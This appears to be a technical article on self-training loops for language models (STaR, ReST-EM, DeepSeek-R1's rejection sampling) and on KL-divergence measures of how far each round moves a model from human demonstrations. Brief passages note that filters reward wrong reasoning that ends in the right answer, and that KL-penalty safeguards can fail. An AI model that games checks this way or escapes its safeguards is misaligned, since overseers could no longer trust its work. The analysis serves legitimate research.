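# Training on self-generated data: how repeated rounds move a model away from human demonstrations

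## Human demonstrations, self-training and the measurement of departure

In machine learning, training on self-generated data means that a model produces examples, a test filters them, and the model trains on those that pass. Developers use the technique mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and usually repeat it many times. A language model first learns to imitate people, because people wrote most of its initial training text. With each round of self-training, its own earlier output makes up more of what it has learned from. How far this moves the model from human behaviour can be partly calculated and partly measured by experiment.

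### What an imitator learns

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. The model generates text by drawing one token at a time according to the next-token probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time.

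Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in the training set as probable as possible. Suppose a hundred people have completed "7 × 8 =", ninety with 56, eight with 54 and two with 63. The best-fitting distribution gives these answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so it reproduces the mistakes as often as people make them. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood. Roboticists, whose data may be recordings of a person driving a car, call it behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define imitation learning as learning from demonstrations without a reward, and with no guarantee that the demonstrator is good at the task.

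Demonstrations here are examples of behaviour or text that people produced. The base model, p₀, is the model after training on such human-derived data and before any self-training. Other models can have some influence on this data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of web text selected by a classifier that was trained on another language model's ratings. The paper also gives the two usual reasons for going beyond demonstrations: expert-written data are expensive and scarce, and once a model approaches the level of its teachers, their feedback may have little left to teach it.

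### The loop

For example, a model might practise school mathematics with an answer key. One of its problems is "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The self-training loop has four steps.

1. **Generate.** The model writes, say, ten worked solutions to each problem.
2. **Filter.** A program compares the last number in each solution with the key and throws away the solutions that disagree.
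3. **Train.** The model trains on the solutions that remain, exactly as it once trained on human text.
4. **Repeat.** The new model writes the next batch of solutions.

One pass through these steps is a round, and p_k denotes the model after k rounds. The acceptance rate, a, is the probability that an output of the current model passes the filter. If one solution in ten ends in 22, a is 0.1 for this problem. Lambert calls the same sequence rejection sampling and describes it with 10 to 30 or more outputs per question and a learned scoring model instead of the example's answer key. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a version with an answer key to datasets including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 for training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produces most of today's reasoning models, is closely related. It also samples attempts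 from the model, checks the results and makes the successful attempts more probable, but it does so through many small adjustments to the parameters.

Step 3 is still imitation. What has changed is the object of imitation, which is now a selection from the model's own output.

People can still supply much of the training loop. In the mathematics example, they wrote the problems and the answers, and chose agreement with the answer key as the test. Zelikman and colleagues also supplied worked examples, typically ten, to show the model what a solution looks like. The model then trains on solutions that no person wrote, and these make up most of the text. The key constrains only the last line of each solution, so one that miscalculates 6 × 12 as 62 and then subtracts 40 arrives at 22 and passes.

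Developers can also remove people from the other parts of the process. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving only if it runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, though they allow outside help from verifiers or teacher models. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), sorts systems by whether a person is in the loop, reviews a machine-generated signal, or is absent. It concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the quality of the filter among the main difficulties of training on language feedback.

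### Measuring the distance between two models

Suppose that one round of training on the baker's problem has the following effect. (The training was imperfect, or the wrong answers would have vanished.)

| Final answer | Base model p₀ | New model p₁ | Density ratio p₁/p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 32 (a slip in the multiplication) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

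The *density ratio* of an output is the new model's probability of that output divided by the old model's. Here it is 5 for the correct answer.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The event "the answer is 22" has probability 0.10 before and 0.50 after, and no other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.40. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent formula, half the sum of the absolute differences across all answers, which here is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40. The distance always lies between 0 and 1.

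*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = Σ p₁(x) ln [p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

with the average taken under the distribution that stands first. For the rolls it is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.4 ln 0.67 + 0.1 ln 0.33, or about 0.53. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. KL divergence is an awkward sort of distance. Exchange the two models and the figure becomes 0.41. It is infinite if the second distribution gives zero to something that the first one does produce. Nor does it obey the triangle inequality, as Gibbs and Su note, so one cannot in general cap the divergence over two rounds by adding up the divergences of each. It also accumulates over independent outcomes: ten problems like the baker's give 5.3 nats. A figure in nats therefore means little until one knows whether it refers to a token, a solution or a whole examination paper.

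Averages can hide the cases that matter most. If the base model does something objectionable once in 10,000 outputs and the new model does it once in 100, the density ratio for that behaviour is 100. Yet the total variation distance is just under 0.01, and the KL divergence is 0.036 nats, a small fraction of the figure for the rolls. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about predicting performance. If one draws N answers from a model and keeps the best, success depends on how often the density ratio between the desired distribution and the model exceeds N. That frequency describes the tail of the ratio's distribution, whereas KL divergence is the mean of the ratio's logarithm. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the text, while the tail measure did not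 grow.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the first two are in its support, and sampling will never produce the third. Language models compute probabilities with a formula that never returns exactly zero, so in principle every text is in the support of every model, which makes the concept nearly useless in practice. A more useful concept is the *effective support*, the set of outputs likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. The number must always be stated because it changes which outputs are included. An answer with probability 0.001 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples and a 99% chance in 5,000.

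*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives its expected value as 1 − (1 − p)^k. On the baker's problem, the base model has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 65%. Over several problems, pass@1 and pass@k for larger k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 45%, but pass@20 falls from 94% to 50%.

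### Departure in distribution, in ability and in manner

"Moving away from human demonstrations" can mean that a model's probabilities have changed, that it can do things people cannot, or that it reaches its answers in a way people would not. Each requires a different kind of evidence, and none implies the others.

KL divergence and total variation measure departure in distribution, which can be concentrated at a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a base model with versions of it after reinforcement learning, position by position, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under a stricter one. The looser recipe had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so such a penalty does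 not fully explain the sparseness. Changes at a few positions can still greatly alter the probability of a whole solution. If training makes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution one and a half times as probable and leaves the rest unchanged, the solution becomes about 3,300 times as probable, because the ratios multiply.

Departure in ability concerns the problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. On this reading, training that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@64 has sharpened the model, and training that raises both has expanded it. A sharpened model may still outperform most people by doing consistently what they do only at their best. It is harder to tell whether a model can do things that no person can. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that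 there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the capability of the humans imitated, and that even a model predicting people who have never existed could not show abilities beyond those of any conceivable human. If that is right, such abilities would have to come from something other than imitation, and the filter is the obvious candidate.

Departure in manner concerns the text between question and answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure it as the KL divergence between human language and the model's, with human language as the first argument. They prove that training on a fixed set of written-out solutions keeps this drift below a finite bound, while rewarding only the final answer allows it to grow without limit because, as in the baker's problem, the test does not check the working. In their example, a small model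 trained by reward on GSM8K confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog.

The theorem about unlimited drift is weaker than it sounds. Its measure is averaged over human language, so it rises sharply whenever a model abandons phrasings that people use, even if every sentence the model still writes is plain English. A model that had settled on one faultless way of setting out a subtraction would count as having drifted very far. The transcripts are better evidence of strangeness, and they include some illegible fragments of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that Sullivan and Koller reproduce. Their reassuring result also assumes that the dataset stays fixed. In a self-training loop, the current model writes a new dataset every round, so a bound on the drift within one round does not by itself limit the drift over twenty.

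### Why it matters, and what needs an answer

One argument for the safety of advanced AI is that a system that only imitates people should do roughly what people would do, and people do not seize control of the world and let humanity die out. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of any human. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Self-training starts with an imitator and adds pressure towards competence, and it may break the link to human behaviour on which the argument depends. Developers often try to preserve this link by penalising KL divergence from a reference model, usually the base model or something near it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything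 I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail.

How much of the link survives depends on four questions, which the baker's problem can illustrate. The first is what determines the size of a single round's step, such as the rise in the correct answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.50, and how that size varies with the acceptance rate. The second is whether many small steps, each perhaps within a permitted limit, can add up to a large one that nobody would have permitted. The third is whether later rounds can reach solutions to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion. Nobody will draw a billion samples for each school problem, but the model that does the sampling changes from round to round, so a solution out of reach for p₀ may be within reach for p₁₀. The fourth is what determines where improvement ends. The process must stop or at least slow down, because problems the model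 never solves yield nothing to train on and problems it always solves yield nothing new. Zelikman and colleagues repeated their loop until performance levelled off, but it remains to be asked whether that level depends on the base model, the problems or the filter.

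## Keeping correct solutions and retraining on them

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early, simple self-training loop for language models, and later methods are easiest to describe by how they differ from it. Many datasets give problems and final answers but no working, so Zelikman and colleagues had the model write the working, which they call a rationale.

### STaR step by step

1. A program puts about ten worked examples in front of each problem, and the model continues the pattern by writing a rationale and an answer. This is *few-shot prompting*, which steers the output without changing the model's parameters.
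2. The model writes one solution per problem by greedy decoding: at each point it takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.
3. The program keeps the rationales whose final answer matches the dataset's.
4. For each problem the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as though the model had managed without. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
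5. The program fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset.)
6. The new model takes over the writing of solutions, and the next round starts with an empty dataset.

Step 4 provides training data even for problems that the model always fails. A model that keeps arriving at 32 rolls in the baker's problem may work back to 72 − 50 once the prompt contains 22. Step 2 draws from p(rationale | problem), while step 4 draws from p(rationale | problem, answer), which can give a high probability to reasoning that the model would almost never produce unaided. The answer key then influences what the model writes as well as which solutions are kept. But a model that has seen the answer can also write nonsense that ends in it. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left rationalization out of their method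 in *Beyond Human Data* because it produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning in preliminary experiments.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Few-shot prompting with rationales | Fine-tuning on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of one to five digits | under 1 for two digits | 76.3 | – | 89.5 |
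| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

Hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% in a single round. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR almost matched the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. People score 89% on the same questions.

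The GSM8K scores are now dated. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, started from a model less than half the size of GPT-J that already solved 41.9% of the problems. The choice of baselines also makes STaR look somewhat better than it should. The fine-tuned GPT-J answers without any working, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of self-training from the benefit of writing out reasoning. A model trained on human-written rationales would have been a fairer baseline, but the results don't include one.

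Even in these experiments, the model's working often differed from people's. On GSM8K, its solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones only 53% to 57% of the time, and otherwise usually had fewer. It once solved a seven-step problem in one step by ignoring redundant information. Crowdworkers who compared rationales for CommonsenseQA were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to the human-written ones, though Zelikman and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people. They also noticed that including worked examples in the prompt limited how far the style of later rationales drifted from the originals.

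The loop needs a starting model that already produces enough correct reasoning to learn from. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, did not, so the loop failed even on addition. When questions are easy to guess, bad reasoning also passes the filter. If a model reasons soundly on 30% of attempts, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest, then with five options 44% of its attempts pass, and about a third of those are lucky guesses. With two options, 65% pass and more than half are guesses. Some of the CommonsenseQA rationales that reached the right answer merely restated the question's requirement and asserted that the chosen option met it.

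### Methods that followed

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 random solutions per problem instead of generating a single greedy one, and ran only one round. Their method, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, first fine-tunes a model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then uses it to generate the samples for each training problem. A program discards solutions with a wrong answer or a false equation, so one that computes 6 × 12 as 62 is removed even if its final answer is correct. Where several solutions use the same equations in the same order, the program keeps one. The researchers then add the remaining solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the combined set.

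Retraining on their own correct solutions raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 35.9% to 41.7% and that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 43.0% to 49.1%. The 33-billion-parameter version did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). About 89 of every hundred solutions it generated were correct, compared with 53 for the 7B model, but it produced only 2.8 distinct correct solutions per problem, compared with 5.3. Retraining LLaMA-7B on correct solutions pooled from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%. The gains apparently came from the variety of correct solutions, and a model that has nearly memorised its training problems produces little variety.

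Zelikman and colleagues found random sampling harmful. At temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often), GPT-J more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and their models improved. Their models were better to begin with, and the equation check removed some of the bad reasoning. Either could explain the different results, but no experiment separates the two explanations.

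ReST, or reinforced self-training, came out of work on machine translation and uses a learned model, rather than an answer key, to score outputs. It trains on each batch of samples several times, raising the cut-off score each time, and mixes in human-written outputs. Singh and colleagues simplified it into ReST-EM, which drops the human outputs, uses a right-or-wrong test and starts each round of fine-tuning from the base model.

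The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. Write O = 1 for the event that a solution y to problem x is correct. The model's chance of success is a sum over every text it might write, which nobody can compute. The procedure therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of that chance:

log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

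Here p_θ is the model and q is an auxiliary distribution over solutions. The expectation step holds the model fixed and picks the best q, which is the model's distribution reweighted by the probability that each solution is correct. With a right-or-wrong test, this means deleting the wrong solutions. The maximisation step holds q fixed and adjusts the parameters to make solutions from q as probable as possible, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Neither step can lower the bound, so generating, filtering and retraining amount to a form of reinforcement learning. But this guarantee assumes both steps are exact, and it covers only the training problems.

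Singh and colleagues saw this limitation when they ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 for training, and the introductory part of APPS, a set of 2,342 programming problems. They drew 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem, and kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. On unseen MATH problems, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse, probably because it overfitted the smaller set of problems. Repeating rounds still helped somewhat on MATH, since a single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%.

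Singh and colleagues also compared two kinds of training data for about 5,000 MATH questions: one human solution per question, or one correct solution per question generated by the model itself. Training on the model's solutions worked better. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would already write.

STaR and ReST-EM discard incorrect solutions, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model, the verifier. It pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. The probability that the trained verifier gives to a new solution is that solution's score. After three rounds of training with 16 samples per problem, the generator writes many candidates at test time and the verifier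 selects one. With models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, this beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming, although some of those methods had only one attempt per problem and V-STaR chose from 64. The generator is not trained on the incorrect solutions, so the distance between p₀ and p_k misses part of what the complete system has learned.

Costello and colleagues asked whether such gains come from repetition or from a growing amount of data. In their method, Think, Prune, Train, the model writes ten solutions per problem, and each round uses the same number of correct ones, 2,000 for GSM8K, with at most one per problem. Each round discards the previous round's data and continues training the latest model. The accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, rose from 41.9% to 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% over four rounds.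 The last gain equals three or four questions in a test of 500. The test also required an exact answer format, so some of the large first gain may have come from learning that format.

In the same experiments, training on 2,000 human solutions gave a pass@1 of 45.5%, compared with 52.5% for the model's own solutions. But with 6,000 examples, human solutions gave the higher pass@20, 85.6% against 81.0%, so the advantage of self-generated text was in reliability (pass@1) and not in coverage (pass@20). Training on 2,000 unfiltered solutions raised pass@1 slightly, to 45.1%, but lowered pass@20 from 76.0% to 71.6%. Omitting the filter can do more damage on long agentic tasks. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 1,181 unfiltered examples gave an average score of 0.205, well below its starting score, while the same number of filtered examples gave 0.421.

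### Starting point, data and weights

STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR return to the original model before each round of training, while ReST and Think, Prune, Train continue from the latest one. Singh and colleagues compared the two procedures on APPS. Scores on APPS itself were similar, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in the training. Restarting protects abilities that the new data do not cover. It does much less to keep the model near human behaviour on the tasks it trains on, because the latest model generates the data. If a habit has spread over five rounds of selection, the sixth dataset contains it, and the base model can learn it in a single round of training. Under *exact retraining*, the idealisation in which the new model reproduces the filtered distribution perfectly, the starting point makes no difference.

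Loops also differ in whether they replace their data each round or accumulate it. V-STaR keeps the human solutions and adds the correct ones from every round, so each dataset mixes human solutions with those of all the earlier models. This slows the model's movement away from human demonstrations, but the human share shrinks quickly. If there is one human solution per problem and each round adds eight from the model, the human share is a ninth after one round and a twenty-fifth after three. STaR, ReST-EM and "Think, Prune, Train" replace the data, so their training sets contain no human solutions from the first round on.

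Methods also differ in how much weight they give each output. A hard filter gives every solution a weight of one or zero. Reward weighting bases the weight on a score, which allows partial credit but can let a common wrong solution outweigh a rare correct one. If the baker's slip in multiplication (probability 0.60) earned half a point and the correct solution (0.10) earned a full point, the slip would still make up three quarters of the weighted data. Reinforcement learning can also use negative weights. The algorithm GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, takes a group of solutions to one problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the correct ones get a weight of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

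A filter can also work on parts of a solution. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step of failed attempts to repair real software. Their method keeps the faulty steps as context but does not train the model to reproduce them, so the model can learn how to recover from a mistake. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, training only on successful attempts improved the share of tasks solved by 2.4%, while also training on the sound steps of failed attempts improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

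### The loop inside larger pipelines

Developers of reasoning models now commonly alternate this kind of filtering with reinforcement learning. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's R1 model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any human-written reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved problems well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read.

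DeepSeek then sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it following their example, and people checked the output. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this material and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

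In the next stage, rejection sampling, the new model wrote several solutions per problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. Fixed rules checked some of the answers, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The company then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from an existing dataset. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on the combined 800,000 examples and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. The general-purpose examples are about a quarter of the total, but they are short, so mathematics, code, science and logic make up about 94% of the text by length.

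After the annotators' work, R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek says it made the change to make the product more engaging, and that the vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering, not a human-like intelligence. Developers can therefore restore a human style after reinforcement learning has reduced it, so a familiar tone is poor evidence that the model still solves problems much as a person would.

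Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo follow the same recipe, and several technical reports from 2026 describe similar stages. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, trained with rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers draw four solutions per question, favour questions on which the retained solutions agree, and retrain from the clean pre-training checkpoint. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and web browsers. Its developers train a separate specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, have another model judge the specialists' attempts, and fine-tune a single model on the roughly 90,000 that pass. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes feeding successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning runs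 back into the supervised data.

A rejection-sampling stage seems to help more when the model has more left to learn. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares preference training with and without this stage beforehand. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 42.8% with the stage and 37.1% without it. A model with 27 billion parameters, which started at 79.0%, reached 79.6% with it and 78.8% without it. This fits with Yuan and colleagues' failure to improve LLaMA-33B. Singh and colleagues saw slightly larger gains in their larger model, but that model was still failing more than half of the MATH test problems.

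### What each method takes from people

The methods differ mainly in their use of human-written solutions.

| Method | Problems | Test of an output | Human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Existing question sets; computer-generated sums | Answer key, also used for hints | About ten worked examples in the prompt |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GSM8K | Answer key and a check of the equations | The full GSM8K training set, kept in the final data |
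| ReST | Texts to translate | Learned scoring model | Mixed into the training data |
| ReST-EM | MATH, APPS | Answer key, unit tests | A few examples in the prompt |
| V-STaR | GSM8K and a set of programming tasks | Answer key, unit tests; learned verifier at test time | The original training set, kept in every round |
| Think, Prune, Train | GSM8K and programming contests | Answer key, programming tests | None in the loop, but the starting models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions |
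| DeepSeek-R1 | Exams, contests, software bug reports and puzzles, some of them computer-generated | Answer keys, unit tests, a language model as judge, readability rules | Model reasoning that annotators rewrote and checked; part of an earlier dataset |

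## How far one round of filtering moves the model

The methods above take different things from people, but they all make some outputs more probable and others less. How far one round moves the model on a given prompt depends on the selection rule. With exact retraining, each of the three usual rules gives a simple formula for the size of the move.

### Pass/fail filters

A pass/fail filter removes the outputs that fail and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. If the acceptance rate is a, the surviving outputs had a total probability of a under the old model. They must now add up to 1, so each becomes 1/a times as probable. Every output that the new model can write has this same density ratio, and so the average of its logarithm is

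KL(new ‖ old) = ln(1/a)

The model solves the baker's problem one time in ten (a = 0.1), so filtering makes each correct solution ten times as probable, and the divergence is 2.30 nats. If the model solved the problem nine times in ten, the factor would be 1.11 and the divergence 0.105 nats. The largest steps therefore come on problems the model nearly always fails, with a divergence of 6.9 nats when it succeeds one time in a thousand.

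Filtering moves the model the smallest distance that makes it pass every time. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that any model that always passes is at least ln(1/a) from the old model, plus its divergence from the filtered distribution, where a is the fraction of the old model's attempts that pass. If a model always answered the baker's problem with one memorised solution that the old model wrote once in 1,000 attempts, it would be 6.9 nats from the old model, 4.6 more than necessary.

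Real training usually stops short of a perfect pass rate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the smallest divergence at which a model can reach a pass rate of μ:

μ ln(μ/a) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − a)]

Raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the model at least 0.51 nats. The imperfectly trained model in the first table of the baker's answers moved slightly more, 0.53 nats, because training also changed the balance among the wrong answers. Raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the model at least 1.76 nats, and going from 0.9 to 1 adds another 0.54 to that minimum.

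### Best-of-n and reward weighting

Where a filter gives scores instead of verdicts, developers often draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that no two outputs tie, and let u be the share of the old model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For the old model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density ratio at rank u is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging its logarithm over the selected outputs gives

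KL(new ‖ old) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats, and for n = 100 it is 3.6 nats. The best outputs become almost n times as probable, while the probability of the worst falls almost to zero. People who pick their favourite from K samples are less consistent than a scoring program, but in the analysis in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), their choices also make no output more than K times as probable in one round.

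*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is close when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long solutions, but it still overestimates the divergence when many outputs share a score. With a right-or-wrong score, taking the best of four on the baker's problem raises the pass rate from 0.10 to 0.34 and moves the model only 0.22 nats.

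The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the old model first, it is infinite after a pass/fail filter, because the new model never writes a failing output. After best-of-n it is finite, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − ln n, which is 1.61 nats for n = 4.

Reward weighting keeps every output and changes its probability according to its reward r:

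new(y) = old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. This distribution also maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the old model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022).

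Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.455, the odds of a correct solution rise ninefold, so one model's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and another's from 0.5 to 0.9. The same β moves the model that started at 0.1 by 0.51 nats and the one that started at 0.5 by 0.37. Dymetman recommends that developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate β from it, since β alone is a poor guide to the result. As β approaches zero, reward weighting becomes the pass/fail filter.

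### The sampler counts as much as the weight

All three rules assume that the old model writes the samples in the ordinary way. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove a more general identity. If a sampler writes output y with probability q(y) and training gives it weight w(y), then fine-tuning fits the distribution

target(y) = q(y) · w(y) / w̄

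where w̄ is the average weight on that prompt. Writing an output twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight. A change to either factor therefore changes what the model learns, even if the developer intended only to make sampling cheaper.

STaR's hints, for example, leave the answer key unchanged but alter q. After training, the model may often write, without a hint, a rationale it once wrote in only one attempt in a million, so neither ln(1/a) nor the 1/a limit on the density ratio still applies.

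The choice of weight matters too. Take two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1 and 0. Weighting by the raw reward gives the first a probability of 1, whereas exponential weighting with β = 1 gives it 0.73. Shu and colleagues compared these two weightings on samples from the same model, Qwen3-8B. Exponential weighting scored 90.7% on GSM8K and 62.0% on MATH, compared with 89.2% and 58.4% for raw-reward weighting. These are single runs, so the smaller gap, on GSM8K, could be due to chance.

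The average weight w̄ also affects how much training data each problem supplies. If a developer keeps every correct sample, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as much data as one it solves 10% of the time. Under exact retraining, this imbalance makes no difference because the model fits every prompt perfectly. A real model will fit the easy problems better, which is why Singh and colleagues capped the number of solutions per problem.

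### An identical filter acts only once

After one round of exact retraining with a pass/fail filter, every output of the new model passes. If the developer applies the same filter to the same prompts again, the pass rate a is 1 and the distance moved, ln(1/a), is 0. The second round and every later one therefore leave the model unchanged.

But the models that Costello and colleagues trained were still improving slightly in the fourth round, with the same answer key. Something that the idealised calculation leaves out must have moved those models after the first round.

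New prompts are the simplest possibility, since each adds a step of ln(1/a) the first time the model trains on it. A problem that was in the prompt set from the start can also add its first step late. If the model solves it once in a hundred attempts and writes ten solutions per round, there is a 90% chance that none is correct and the problem contributes nothing to that round, so it may not enter the training data until round three or four.

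The filter may also change, as in ReST, which raises its cut-off score as training proceeds. If half of the model's outputs score above 0.7 and a tenth score above 0.9, a first round at the lower cut-off moves the model by ln 2 (0.69 nats). A second round at the higher cut-off keeps a fifth of the remaining outputs and moves the model by another ln 5 (1.61 nats).

Graded selection needs no such change, because some outputs still score better than others after each round, and the model keeps moving until those differences in reward are gone. Two rounds of best-of-four have the same effect as one round of best-of-sixteen. Reward weighting keeps moving the model even when the reward is only right or wrong, because it never removes the wrong answers completely. With β = 0.455, the pass rate on the baker's problem rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988 in three rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative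 Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on curated samples alone converges to the outputs with the highest reward.

### Generalisation and imperfect fitting

The calculation also treats each prompt as a separate distribution, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on the baker's problem changes the model's answers to other subtraction problems, and perhaps to questions about baking. The next round therefore starts with different acceptance rates on those prompts, even if none of their answers have been filtered yet.

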